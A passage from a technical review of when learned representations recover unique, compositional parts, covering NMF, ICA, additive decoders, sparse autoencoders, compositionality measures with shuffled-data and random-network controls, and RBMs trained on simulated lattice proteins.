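is then 1 for the local weights and about 0.38 for the global ones. Adding fields cannot change this ratio, because they cancel out. With enough samples, anyone could tell which of the two RBMs produced the data. The answer could also be the global one, since breaking the tie does not in itself favour local parts. Nor does ruling out one alternative establish uniqueness, which requires ruling out all of them.

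### Parts that can only add

In 1999, Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung proposed non-negative matrix factorisation as a way to find the parts of objects. It describes each image as a sum of basis images and allows no negative numbers in the basis images or their coefficients, so parts cannot cancel each other out. Donoho and Stodden show in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* that this restriction alone is not enough to determine the parts. If every pixel is at least slightly bright in every image, many factorisations fit the data. For example, two-pixel images with values between 1 and 2 are non-negative sums of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but also of (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1).

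Donoho and Stodden prove uniqueness for image collections that follow three rules:

1. Each image is a non-negative sum of parts, and each part appears in one of several positions.
2. Each part in each position has a pixel of its own, which no other part or position lights up.
3. The collection contains every combination of positions.

If the number of basis images equals r, the number of part–position pairs, the factorisation must recover the true parts, up to their order and scale. Donoho and Stodden prove this with convex duality, but a more elementary argument also works. All the images that lack a particular part in a particular position are dark at the pixel belonging to that pair. Since nothing can cancel, every basis image that contributes to them must be dark there too. These images vary in r − 1 independent ways, so they require r − 1 of the basis images, and only the remaining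 one can light up the pixel. Repeating the argument for every such pixel shows that each basis image lights up exactly one of them, so each is one of the true parts.

Donoho and Stodden tested this on 256 drawings of a swimmer with a fixed torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm found all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several basis images. The torso violates the conditions for a unique set of parts because it is in every drawing, so nothing determines which basis image it belongs to.

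The drawings in the first section break the third rule because each contains exactly four of the twelve strokes. The elementary argument still applies, since for each stroke, 330 of the 495 drawings lack it, and those 330 vary in the required eleven independent ways. The strokes are therefore the only set of twelve non-negative basis images that can build these drawings. Finding such a factorisation can still be hard because the general problem is NP-complete, but efficient algorithms exist when each part has a pixel that no other part uses.

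### Independent, non-Gaussian sources

Independent component analysis (ICA) allows negative numbers but assumes that the data are a linear mixture of statistically independent sources. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that these sources are identifiable if they are non-Gaussian, according to *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018).

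The first step is to transform the data linearly so that all variables are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, which leaves only a rotation unknown. If the sources are Gaussian, every rotation gives the same distribution and the problem has no unique solution, just as in the quadratic RBM. If they are not Gaussian, mixing independent sources brings them closer to a Gaussian. Suppose two sources each take the values −1 and +1 with equal probability, so that their fourth power averages 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives variables that equal −√2, 0 or √2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and their fourth power averages 2. For a Gaussian with the same variance, the average is 3. The original sources are the least Gaussian choice, so an algorithm can find them by searching for the rotation that takes this average furthest from 3.

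Tubiana and colleagues note that RBM training resembles FastICA, a standard algorithm for independent component analysis. The first term of the RBM's weight update, the average over the data, has the same form in FastICA and favours non-Gaussian features if the hidden units are nonlinear. FastICA keeps the features different from one another by making them uncorrelated, whereas an RBM does so through the second term of its update, the average over the model's samples. The resemblance helps explain why nonlinear RBMs can find meaningful features, but it does not prove that those features are unique.

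Independence is a strong assumption. A swimmer's limb can be in only one position at a time, so the 16 limb positions are not independent, and Donoho and Stodden point out that ICA does not apply to them.

ICA can also help to compare networks. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove that if training always leads to the same outputs, the internal representations also agree up to a rotation and an error, which is small if the later layers barely stretch or shrink distances. Applying ICA to each network separately should remove most of the rotation. For masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing patches of images, ICA improved agreement by nearly 60% as much as fitting the best rotation using both networks. For two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the figure was 25%.

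### Why unrestricted models have no unique parts

Disentanglement means giving each underlying factor of the data, such as an object's position or brightness, its own variable in the representation. Locatello and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this from the data alone if the factors are independent and the decoder, which turns them into data, can be any function. Their proof constructs a second set of factors that fits equally well:

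1. Replace the value of each factor with the probability of a value at most that high, which makes every factor uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the Gaussians with a matrix that has no zero entries, so that every new variable mixes all the old ones.
4. Undo the second step and then the first.

The new factors are independent and have the same distribution as the old ones. For example, if position and brightness are both uniform between 0 and 1 and the rotation is 45 degrees, a position of 0.9 and a brightness of 0.5 become 0.82 and 0.82. Moving the object to 0.6 without changing its brightness gives 0.57 and 0.57, so a change in one old factor changes both new ones. A decoder that first reverses the four steps produces the same images with the same probabilities, so no method can identify the real factors from images alone.

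Linear ICA avoids this problem for non-Gaussian sources because it allows only linear decoders. The four steps are nonlinear for such sources, so the alternative decoder is nonlinear too.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six disentanglement methods on seven image datasets with known factors. On average, the method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. No score they could compute without knowing the factors reliably identified the good models. They conclude that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, but that researchers should state which assumptions about the data and the model make it possible.

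### Decoders with limited interaction

Restricting the decoder can make parts identifiable even if they are not independent. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study decoders that draw each object separately and add up the results:

f(z) = Σ_B f_B(z_B)

Each block z_B contains the variables of one object, for example its horizontal and vertical position.

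Suppose that a learned additive decoder f̂ reproduces all the training images from its own variables ẑ. Each true variable is then some function v_k of the learned ones, and f̂(ẑ) = f(v(ẑ)). With two objects and one variable each, differentiate both sides first with respect to ẑ₁ and then with respect to ẑ₂. The left side becomes zero, because no term of an additive decoder contains both variables. The right side gives

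Σ_k [ f_k′ · ∂²v_k/∂ẑ₁∂ẑ₂ + f_k″ · (∂v_k/∂ẑ₁)(∂v_k/∂ẑ₂) ] = 0

where f_k′ and f_k″ are vectors with one entry per pixel. If these four vectors are linearly independent, every factor that multiplies them must be zero. At any given point, each true variable therefore depends on ẑ₁ or ẑ₂ but not on both. If the decoder is linear, f_k″ is zero and the argument fails, which again allows arbitrary rotations.

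Lachapelle and colleagues extend this from single points to the whole dataset by also assuming that the range of training examples is connected and that different values of a block always produce different images. The result then identifies the blocks but not the variables within them, so a model could still describe a ball's position in tilted or distorted coordinates.

Additivity also implies that the model can draw new combinations. Once the decoder has learned how each object looks for every value of its block, adding the separate images gives the correct result even for values that never occurred together. Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on images of two balls that move up and down, with no training image showing both balls in the upper half. They scored how well the learned variables matched the balls' heights, with a maximum score of 100. On the unseen combinations, the additive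 decoder scored 89.5 and an unrestricted decoder scored 73.7, although both had reconstructed the training images with very small errors.

Additive decoders cannot represent one object hiding another, and the theorem does not cover scenes with two indistinguishable objects. The theorem also requires variables that change continuously, so it does not apply to strokes that are either present or absent. In practice, models that learn to separate objects usually use masks to assign each pixel to an object, and masking is not additive.

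Other results allow different amounts of interaction between parts. An earlier theorem by Jack Brady and colleagues requires each pixel to depend on only one object at a time, which is stricter than additivity. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) prove that autoencoders can handle new combinations of objects if the decoder is suitably restricted and the encoder remains consistent with it, meaning that encoding a decoded image returns the original representation. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024), also led by Brady, allows parts to interact, as long as they do so in simpler ways than the elements within a part. A representation that grouped half of one object with half of another could then be detected, because its blocks would interact in complex ways.

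### Hierarchies of concepts

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, assume that concepts form a hierarchy, without limiting interactions to a particular formula. A caption determines high-level concepts such as "peacock", which determine lower-level ones such as "beak" and "tail", and so on down to the pixels. A model trained on images of chickens eating rice can learn how a beak picks up rice, then use this to draw a peacock eating rice.

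According to their first theorem, a model can produce a new combination if, for every variable in the hierarchy, some training combination covers all the values that the variable's direct causes can take. The training combination can differ from variable to variable. The condition is easier to meet if each variable has few direct causes, so sparse connections help here too.

Their second theorem states when the hierarchy itself is identifiable. Images must preserve all information about the concepts, and concepts on the same level must be independent once the level above is known. The level above must also affect each concept differently, which for n concepts requires at least 2n + 1 different states of that level. The proof works from the top down. Captions identify the first level of concepts, which is then used in the same way to identify the next level. Captions supply information that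 images alone do not contain, so this result does not contradict the impossibility theorem.

### Sparse autoencoders

The uniqueness theorems for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on sparsity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that, in the limit of extreme sparsity, an SAE recovers the true features and this solution is unique. It suggests that such sparsity may be one reason SAEs work well in some cases.

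In that limit, almost every example has at most one active feature. Features therefore rarely combine, so the guarantee does not cover compositional representations. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several active features per example but requires the features' directions to be almost orthogonal. Its theorem shows that the smallest set of features that explains the data can be identified, even when their number is not known in advance.

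Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask only whether two SAEs trained on the same data would agree. They first prove that two SAEs can have the same features and still disagree about which ones are active. Suppose both SAEs have the four features (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5)/1.12 and (0.5, 1)/1.12. The activity vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, and also about 0.75 times the sum of the last two. One SAE could therefore describe it using the first two features, and the other using the last two.

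Their positive result requires a low reconstruction error and features that remain distinct when they occur together. For the features active in any two observed examples, every combination z of their strengths must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where the columns of D are the feature directions and δ is small. This prevents two different descriptions built from these features from giving the same activity. In addition, the features must occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. Examples with the same active features then fill out a subspace, which any other accurate SAE has to reproduce. If two such subspaces share only one feature, they intersect along its direction. As the reconstruction error approaches zero, both the features and their strengths must agree, up to order and sign.

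When Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello formalised the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, they found that their original condition on the variety of strengths was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

They also tested their SAEs on artificial data with 4,096 known features in 768 dimensions. With a more powerful encoder, the sets of active features in two training runs overlapped by 99.7%. On activations from Pythia-160M, the overlap was only 37.5%, even though the SAE with this encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions they compared. They suspect that training fails to find the best solution, which the theorem does not address.

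### Using a theorem when its assumptions are uncertain

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues distinguish between statistical identifiability, which means that every training run produces the same representation, and structural identifiability, which means that this representation matches the factors that generated the data. Researchers can test the first by training a model several times. If the runs disagree, at least one of the theorem's conditions does not hold. Even if the runs agree, their shared representation may not match the true factors, which are unknown for natural data.

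Some assumptions can be tested, at least partly. Pixels that are never dark show that the data violate Donoho and Stodden's rules, and if an additive decoder reconstructs overlapping objects poorly, that is evidence against additivity. For an SAE, researchers can estimate how distinct the features are in the combinations that occur, although checking every possible combination is infeasible. Independence is harder to establish. Finding independent variables does not show that they are the true factors, because the impossibility proof constructs wrong factors that are also independent.

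Good performance is weak evidence for the assumptions behind a method. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the hierarchy of concepts is hard to verify on real data. They point instead to their image generator's score of 79.3 on a benchmark of complex prompts, compared with 74.9 for the best baseline in their main comparison. They emphasise sparse interactions in their theory, but when they removed the part of the training objective that encourages them, the scores for depicting objects and their relations rose slightly, while others fell.

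A more specific test of a consequence of the theorem is to compare the directions ICA finds with random ones. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues applied ICA to a model of microscope images of cells, trained classifiers to recognise cells with one edited gene, and tested them on plates of cells left out of training. For edits to the gene MTOR, the classifiers ranked an edited sample above an unedited one 70.5% of the time with the ICA variables, and 67.9% of the time after a random rotation of the same data. ICA also did better than random rotation for the other five genes. A rotation neither adds nor removes information, so the difference must come from the particular directions that ICA selected. Those directions help with this task, but they need not correspond to separate biological causes.

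## Measures of compositionality and the controls they need

To test whether a trained restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has a compositional representation, researchers estimate how many connections its hidden units have, how many of those units are strongly active at once, and how much the units' features overlap. More general measures quantify how well a set of parts can rebuild a representation, or how much a description in terms of parts can compress it. Several of these quantities can suggest compositionality even in a model that has learned nothing. Researchers therefore run null controls, in which they repeat the analysis on shuffled data or untrained networks.

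### Counting connections and active units

In the theory of random RBMs, each weight is either zero or not. In a trained RBM, no weight is exactly zero, so it is unclear which ones to count. A fixed threshold does not work well because the typical size of the weights varies between RBMs, between hidden units and over the course of training. Tubiana and Monasson use the participation ratio instead. For a list of numbers x₁, x₂, … and an exponent a, it is

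PRₐ(x) = (Σᵢ |xᵢ|ᵃ)² / Σᵢ |xᵢ|²ᵃ

If K of the numbers have the same size and the others are zero, the ratio equals K for any exponent. Multiplying all the numbers by a constant does not change the ratio. A higher exponent reduces the influence of small numbers.

To estimate the weight sparsity p, Tubiana and Monasson use an exponent of 2 and average over the M hidden units:

p = (1/MN) Σⱼ [ (Σᵢ wᵢⱼ²)² / Σᵢ wᵢⱼ⁴ ]

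Suppose a hidden unit has 78 weights of 1 and 706 weights of 0.05. The estimate is 0.104, close to the fraction of large weights, 78/784. Multiplying every weight by ten would leave the estimate unchanged, but would increase the number of weights above a threshold of 0.1 from 78 to all 784.

For the number of strongly active hidden units, L, they use an exponent of 3:

L = (Σⱼ hⱼ³)² / Σⱼ hⱼ⁶

With three units at 10 and twenty at 1, this gives 3020²/3,000,020, or about 3.0. An exponent of 1 gives 50²/320, or about 7.8, because the weak units count too much. An exponent of 2 fails when there are many weak units. It gives 3.4 with twenty of them but about 55 with a thousand, whereas an exponent of 3 gives 5.3 with a thousand. In the theory, the activity of a strong unit grows as √N, and the number of weak units grows as N. The squares of the weak activities therefore add up to as much as the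 square of a strong one, but the sum of their cubes becomes negligible compared with the cube of a strong one.

The high exponent has a drawback when the strong units differ in strength. For example, activities of 10, 5 and 5 give an L of only 1.5.

Both estimates also need a baseline. If 400 hidden units had independent, normally distributed activities, the representation would be intricate, but L would be only about 70. Weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero give a p of about 1/3, although none of them is zero. The digit RBM has about 20 active units and a p of about 0.1, both well below these baselines.

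Some RBMs have hidden units that can also take negative values and whose most common activity is not zero. Tubiana and colleagues subtract this value before computing L, so that a unit counts only when its activity differs from that value.

L can also be too high because several hidden units have learned the same feature. Tubiana and colleagues measure the overlap between units j and k by

Oⱼₖ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼwᵢₖ / √(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ² · Σᵢ wᵢₖ²)

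which is 1 for identical patterns of weights, −1 for opposite ones and 0 for unrelated ones. They then give each unit a weight of one divided by the number of units, including itself, with which it overlaps by more than 0.9. If three parts are active and each has two identical units, the uncorrected L is 6 and the corrected one is 3.

They applied this correction to RBMs trained on artificial protein sequences, with between 1 and 400 hidden units. Beyond about 100 units, most additional units duplicated existing features, and the corrected L levelled off at about 12. In RBMs with quadratic hidden units and no penalty on the weights, L kept growing with the size of the hidden layer and reached about 50. How L changes with model size is more informative than any single value of L, because the number of parts in a protein should not depend on the size of the model.

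Good values of p, L and overlap do not guarantee that the features are useful parts. For the invented drawings with four of twelve strokes, an RBM whose hidden units each copy one of the 60 pixels has a p of 1/60, an L of 20 and no overlap. Tubiana and colleagues never found such units in their RBMs, since a hidden unit connected to one visible unit has the same effect as a field. Other kinds of model may well have them.

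### Rebuilding a representation from known parts

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposes a measure for any model that turns inputs into vectors or strings of symbols. It requires a description of how each input is built from basic parts, in the form of a tree. For a picture of a green square and a blue triangle, the tree is ((green, square), (blue, triangle)). The researcher also chooses a function for combining two representations, such as addition, and a distance δ between representations. The procedure has three steps:

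1. Assign a vector to each basic part.
2. Combine these vectors according to each input's tree, which gives a predicted representation f̂(x).
3. Adjust the vectors until the predictions are as close as possible to the model's actual representations f(x).

The average distance that remains is the tree reconstruction error:

TRE = (1/n) Σₓ δ(f(x), f̂(x))

For example, suppose a model represents a green square by the number 5, a green triangle by 6, a blue square by 8 and a blue triangle by 9. With addition, the error is zero, because green can be 2, blue 5, square 3 and triangle 4. If the blue triangle were 11 instead, no assignment would fit all four objects, and the smallest possible average error would be 0.5.

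The researcher must restrict the combining function in advance. Andreas shows that an unrestricted function can always reach zero error if every input has its own tree, because it can list the correct result for each combination.

Andreas compared the measure with human judgements, using learned vectors for two-word phrases. Phrases that people rated as more compositional tended to have lower errors (correlation −0.34). "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" some of the highest.

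He also trained 100 pairs of networks to communicate. One network saw two objects and sent a string of characters, from which the other had to work out the objects' attributes. A third of the possible object pairs never occurred in training. Languages with lower errors had a smaller gap between performance on familiar and new pairs (r = 0.50). But they also tended to perform worse overall (r = 0.57 between error and reward), largely because many were trivial. A network that always sends the same message has a very low error and performs equally poorly on familiar and new pairs. A low error was not necessary for generalisation either, since two languages with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 earned almost the same reward on new pairs, 0.61 and 0.59.

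### Compressing a representation

For most models, nobody knows the correct parts in advance. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) defines the parts as those that allow the shortest description of the representation. The definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(Z), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs Z. Here, Z is the list of activity vectors that a model assigns to a set of examples.

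They assume that the shortest program describes each vector by a "sentence", a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and then translates the sentences into vectors. Its length has four components:

- K(p_w), the rules that determine how likely each sentence is
- K(W|p_w), the sentences W themselves
- K(f), the function f that translates sentences into vectors
- K(Z|W, f), the corrections needed where the translation is inexact

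Their measure of compositionality is the ratio

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

The numerator is the sum of all four components, and the denominator is the sum of the last two. The ratio is high if the representation can express a lot and a simple function can translate the sentences.

Suppose we have 10,000 pictures of objects, each with one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions. A three-word sentence describing an object needs about 10 bits, so 10,000 sentences need about 100,000 bits. Suppose also that each vector takes 300 bits, the translation is exact and the rules for the sentences take almost no bits to describe. If each word determines its own third of the vector, the function needs a table of 30 entries with 100 bits each, or 3,000 bits, and C(Z) is about 34. If the vectors have no such structure, the function needs a separate entry for each of the 1,000 possible objects, or 300,000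 bits, and C(Z) is about 1.3. With ten times as many pictures, the scores would be about 330 and 4.3, so scores are comparable only when they are computed on the same number of examples.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated C(Z) only for artificial representations they had generated with known rules. As intended, C(Z) rose with sentence length and fell when a word's meaning depended on its neighbours. They outlined a way to estimate C(Z) for real models but did not carry it out.

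They did estimate a simpler version, in which the sentences are given and only the translation is unknown. They trained a network to predict each vector from its sentence, using a growing share of the data, and added up its errors on each new example. In a communication game similar to Andreas's, networks trained in the usual way scored 1, the lowest possible value, meaning their languages were arbitrary. Networks scored higher when they were periodically reset and had to start by learning the previous generation's language.

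### Structure that appears only in the whole

In October 2026, a group with the same lead author proposed a definition that applies to objects, such as strings, images or datasets, and does not involve a model's representation of them. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, divide the shortest description of an object x into a model mₓ, which contains its regularities, and the remaining details. If x consists of two parts a and b, its novel compositional structure is

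C(a, b → x) = K(mₓ | m_a, m_b)

This is the amount of information needed to describe the regularities of the whole if those of the parts are already known.

They explain this with computer programs, where the model corresponds to a library of reusable functions. Suppose two programs each contain the same long block of code once. Turning the block into a function would not shorten either program alone, but it does shorten the two together, so the whole has a function that neither part had. If both programs already use the same library, or if they are unrelated, combining them produces no novel structure. The definition therefore differs from mutual information, which measures how much shorter a joint description is than two separate ones and is high for two programs that use the same library.

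Applying the definition repeatedly, from small pieces up to the whole object, shows at which scales new structure appears. Elmoznino and colleagues tested this by evolving strings of 128 symbols, using a compression algorithm that replaces repeated sequences with rules. When they rewarded new structure at every scale, the strings' rules were built from other rules. Rewarding only the total amount of structure produced more and longer rules, but fewer levels of them. Images evolved for new structure at every scale had more unified motifs, while those evolved for total structure often consisted of unrelated coloured bands.

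These experiments show that approximations of the definition favour nested reuse. It is not yet known how much the scores depend on the compression algorithm. The result also depends on how one divides the object. Elmoznino and colleagues leave open which division is right, but conjecture that it is the one with the largest total of novel structure.

### Where the measures disagree

All the measures of representations give good scores to a model with one unit for each of the twelve strokes, but they react differently to changes:

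- **Rotating the units.** Each new unit has weights to all 60 pixels, and p rises from 0.08 to about 0.4. The tree reconstruction error remains zero, because the vectors for the strokes still add up to the vector for the drawing. C(Z) falls only because the program must also describe the rotation. Of these measures, only p depends on whether a person can read single units.
- **Exchanging the activity patterns of different drawings at random.** L and C(Z) stay the same, because the collection of patterns has not changed. The tree reconstruction error becomes large, since the patterns no longer match the strokes in the drawings. C(Z) can therefore be high even if the parts of the representation do not correspond to parts of the data.
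- **Giving every drawing the same activity pattern.** The tree reconstruction error is zero again, because each of the four strokes can account for a quarter of the pattern. If the pattern has four equally active units, L is 4. C(Z) is about 1, its minimum, since the representation expresses nothing.

The 2026 definition applies to the drawings themselves. Under this definition, a random sequence of symbols followed by an exact copy has novel structure, although it contains only one part, used twice. Each half of a large collection of stroke drawings is enough to discover all twelve strokes, so combining the halves reveals nothing new. The strokes would appear as novel structure only when much smaller groups of drawings are combined.

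### Shuffled data

A good score may come from the method or the data format rather than from anything the model has learned. Tubiana and colleagues checked for this by arranging their artificial protein sequences as rows of a table and shuffling each column independently. This shuffling preserves the amino acid frequencies at each position but removes the correlations between positions. With enough data, a model trained on the shuffled table should find no features that involve several positions.

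In one study, researchers trained each type of model five times on the original data and on shuffled data, and compared the importance of the features. For restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), they measured importance by the size of a unit's weights after rescaling its activity to a variance of 1. The features from the original data were clearly separate from those from the shuffled data in RBMs and in variational autoencoders, which encode each example as a probability distribution over hidden variables and learn to reconstruct the example from it. In principal component analysis and independent component analysis, only a few features stood out from the shuffled data. Penalties that encouraged sparse weights increased this number slightly.

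Tubiana and colleagues conclude that principal component analysis greatly underestimates how many groups of related positions can be detected in protein sequences. The control shows that the RBM features depend on correlations in the data, but a feature that combines several correlated groups into one could also pass it.

Shuffling is an even weaker test when neighbouring data points are similar. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to networks that solve physical equations, and looks for known concepts in their activity. Shuffling a concept's values across positions and times destroys its smoothness, so every concept passed easily. Even an untrained network computes many smooth functions of position and time. *PhysSAE* therefore compares each network with five untrained ones of the same design and with networks trained on other equations, all analysed in the same way. A result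 counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the results from these comparison networks.

### Random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, treats such comparisons as a statistical test. Researchers apply their method to the real network and to B randomised ones, and compute a score T for how well the resulting explanation fits. The p-value is

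(1 + number of randomised networks with a score of at least T_obs) / (B + 1)

where T_obs is the score of the real network. A p-value of 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 randomised networks.

SAEs often produce features that are easy to describe in words, which many researchers have taken as evidence that they find a model's real features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on three randomised versions:

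- the model as it was before training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random ones of similar size
- the same, except that the original word vectors were kept

They also included a control in which every word received a new random vector each time it occurred.

A language model then described each feature, based on texts that activated it. Each description was scored by how well the same model could use it to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature. For features from the largest model studied, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one.

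An untrained transformer still gives each word a consistent starting vector, so an SAE can find features for individual words, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained models, which suggests more abstract features, but not in the randomised models, where most features responded to one or a few words. They stress that SAEs may still find learned features in trained models, but that average description scores cannot show whether they do.

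Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues showed in 2023 that description scores separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones, which agrees with the larger gap in small Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more of the structure of chess games from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many of its concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a fork, need not be rare.

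A newer control randomises parts of the SAE instead of the language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which some components keep their random initial values. The partly random SAEs performed comparably on all four types of evaluation, including reconstruction and interpretability, and some of their features corresponded to abstract concepts. This may be because a trained model's activations contain so much information about the input that many different sets of directions respond to recognisable topics. A clear description of an SAE feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction as a part.

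## Small models checked against known interactions and laboratory results

The most direct way to test whether a model's parts reflect real structure in the data is to train it on data whose interactions are known. Tubiana and colleagues did this with simulated proteins, whose amino acids interact according to fixed rules. No complete list of interactions exists for natural proteins, RNA molecules or brains, but researchers can compare a model's features with known structures and laboratory measurements. Restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs) have done well in several of these comparisons, although researchers have mostly checked the features that were easiest to interpret.

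### Simulated proteins with known contacts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In the simplified version that Tubiana and colleagues studied, the chain has 27 amino acids, one for each site of a 3 × 3 × 3 cube, and can fold in 103,406 different ways. Two amino acids are in contact if they are neighbours in the cube but not along the chain. Each contact has an energy that depends on the two amino acids, and the energy E(v; S) of a sequence v in a fold S is the sum over the fold's 28 contacts. The probability that the sequence adopts this fold is

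P_fold(v; S) = exp(−E(v; S)) / Σ_S′ exp(−E(v; S′))

where the sum runs over all possible folds. A sequence therefore folds reliably only if its energy is much lower in one fold than in all the others.

Tubiana and colleagues chose one fold and generated 36,000 sequences that each adopt it with a probability above 99.5%. They trained an RBM with 100 hidden units on these sequences and gave it no information about the contacts.

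Each hidden unit has 20 weights per site, one for each type of amino acid. Its input is the sum of the 27 weights that match the sequence, one per site. One hidden unit has large weights mainly at sites 3 and 26, which are in contact. At site 3, positively charged amino acids have positive weights and negatively charged ones have negative weights. At site 26, the signs are reversed.

Suppose that all these weights are either 1.5 or −1.5. A positive charge at site 3 and a negative one at site 26 then give an input of 3, the reverse gives −3, and two charges of the same sign give 0. The inputs from the actual sequences cluster around these three values. Hidden units of this type can be negative as well as positive, and this unit's contribution to the log-probability grows roughly with the square of its input. If the contribution were exactly I²/2, it would be 4.5 for opposite charges and 0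 for charges of the same sign, making opposite charges about 90 times as likely, other things being equal. The feature therefore amounts to a rule that if both sites are charged, their charges should be opposite.

A second hidden unit also has its largest weights at sites 3 and 26, but it distinguishes charged amino acids from hydrophobic (water-repelling) ones. Two hydrophobic amino acids can also form a favourable contact, so the RBM needs both units to describe the different ways of filling these two sites.

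Some features involve more sites. One responds both to a bond between cysteines at sites 5 and 22, which about a third of the sequences have, and to a triangle of cysteines at sites 5, 11 and 22. The triangle is an artefact of the simulated data that the RBM learned correctly. It could not form in a real protein, where each cysteine can bond to only one other, but the simulation's energies allow it.

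Another feature combines charges at sites 1, 18 and 20 with charges at the distant sites 3 and 26. As a result, sites 1 and 26 often have the same charge even though they don't touch in the chosen fold. They do touch in a similar competing fold, where like charges repel and raise the energy, so the feature helps prevent misfolding. A feature that doesn't match a contact therefore isn't necessarily wrong, even when all the interactions are known.

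### Comparison with other methods

Tubiana and colleagues compared the RBM with other methods that also used 100 features and a penalty to keep the weights sparse. They adjusted each penalty so that the typical feature was about as sparse as in the RBM. They then counted the features concentrated on two or three sites, ignoring any site with less than half the total weight of the feature's strongest site.

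| Method | Two-site features | Of these, real contacts | Three-site features | Of these, real triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBM | 49 | 47 | 18 | 16 |
| Sparse principal component analysis | 25 | 15 | 24 | 3 |
| Noisy sparse autoencoder | 29 | 20 | 19 | 7 |
| Sparse variational autoencoder, linear encoder | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Sparse variational autoencoder, nonlinear encoder | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

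The fold has 28 contacts among 351 possible pairs of sites, so a pair chosen at random would be a contact only 8% of the time. All five methods did much better. The RBM had 47 correct features, so some of them must correspond to the same contact. The variational autoencoders made no errors with pairs but found at most eight of the contacts.

Sparse principal component analysis has to reconstruct each sequence from 100 numbers, although a full description takes 27 × 20 = 540. It must also encode variation at single sites that is unrelated to other sites, so it saves space by grouping together sites that do not interact. In an RBM, the fields on the visible units account for variation at single sites, and the hidden units can then represent relationships between sites.

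The noisy autoencoder receives sequences in which 20% of the amino acids have been replaced at random, and it has to recover the originals. This forces it to use relationships between sites, which probably explains why it did somewhat better than sparse principal component analysis.

Variational autoencoders also involve some randomness, but they assume that the features are independent and normally distributed, whereas many features in these proteins are correlated. Only about 20 of their 100 features remained connected to the sequence, and Tubiana and colleagues suspect that the assumption of independence is responsible. The sequences these models generated were also less diverse and folded less reliably than those from the RBM.

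Ordinary principal component analysis and independent component analysis have a similar problem. Neither could separate two of the RBM's charge features, which usually occur together but are combined in the opposite way in a small fraction of the sequences. The first principal component was roughly the sum of the two features.

The comparison covers a single fold, and the researchers who developed the RBM method also chose the settings for the methods it was compared with. Still, it shows that sparse weights alone do not lead to the correct parts, since features of similar sparsity matched the contacts in one method and often missed them in another.

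### How many hidden units are needed

The size of the hidden layer also affects which features an RBM learns. With a single hidden unit, the weights extend over the whole chain and resemble the first principal component. With two, a feature covering cysteine bonds across the protein also appears. As Tubiana and colleagues added more units, the features shrank to a few sites, often in contact. The weight sparsity p fell until there were 50 to 100 hidden units, and finally reached about 2/27, the value for a feature with two sites.

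Over the same range, the number of strongly active hidden units, L, rose from about 1 to its plateau of about 12, roughly following the 1/p law predicted for random RBMs.

All the interactions in these proteins are between pairs of sites, but someone who examined only the smallest RBM might conclude that the proteins have no local parts. The features of a model that is too small can therefore be misleading about the data, even if each is easy to describe.

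### Designing sequences by fixing a hidden unit

An RBM can generate sequences with a chosen feature. Sampling alternates between the two layers as usual, but one hidden unit keeps a fixed value.

Tubiana and colleagues fixed the value of the unit that links the charges at sites 1, 3, 18, 20 and 26. Positive and negative values produced sequences with opposite patterns of charges at these sites. The new sequences differed from the closest training sequence at about 40% of their 27 sites, but still had a high probability of folding correctly, which the researchers could calculate exactly.

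A related experiment fixed two of the RBM's units, each describing a group of three sites, to a combination of values that never occurs in the training data. The RBM generated sequences that had both features, and these designs also folded well. A model that had only memorised which features occur together would have failed.

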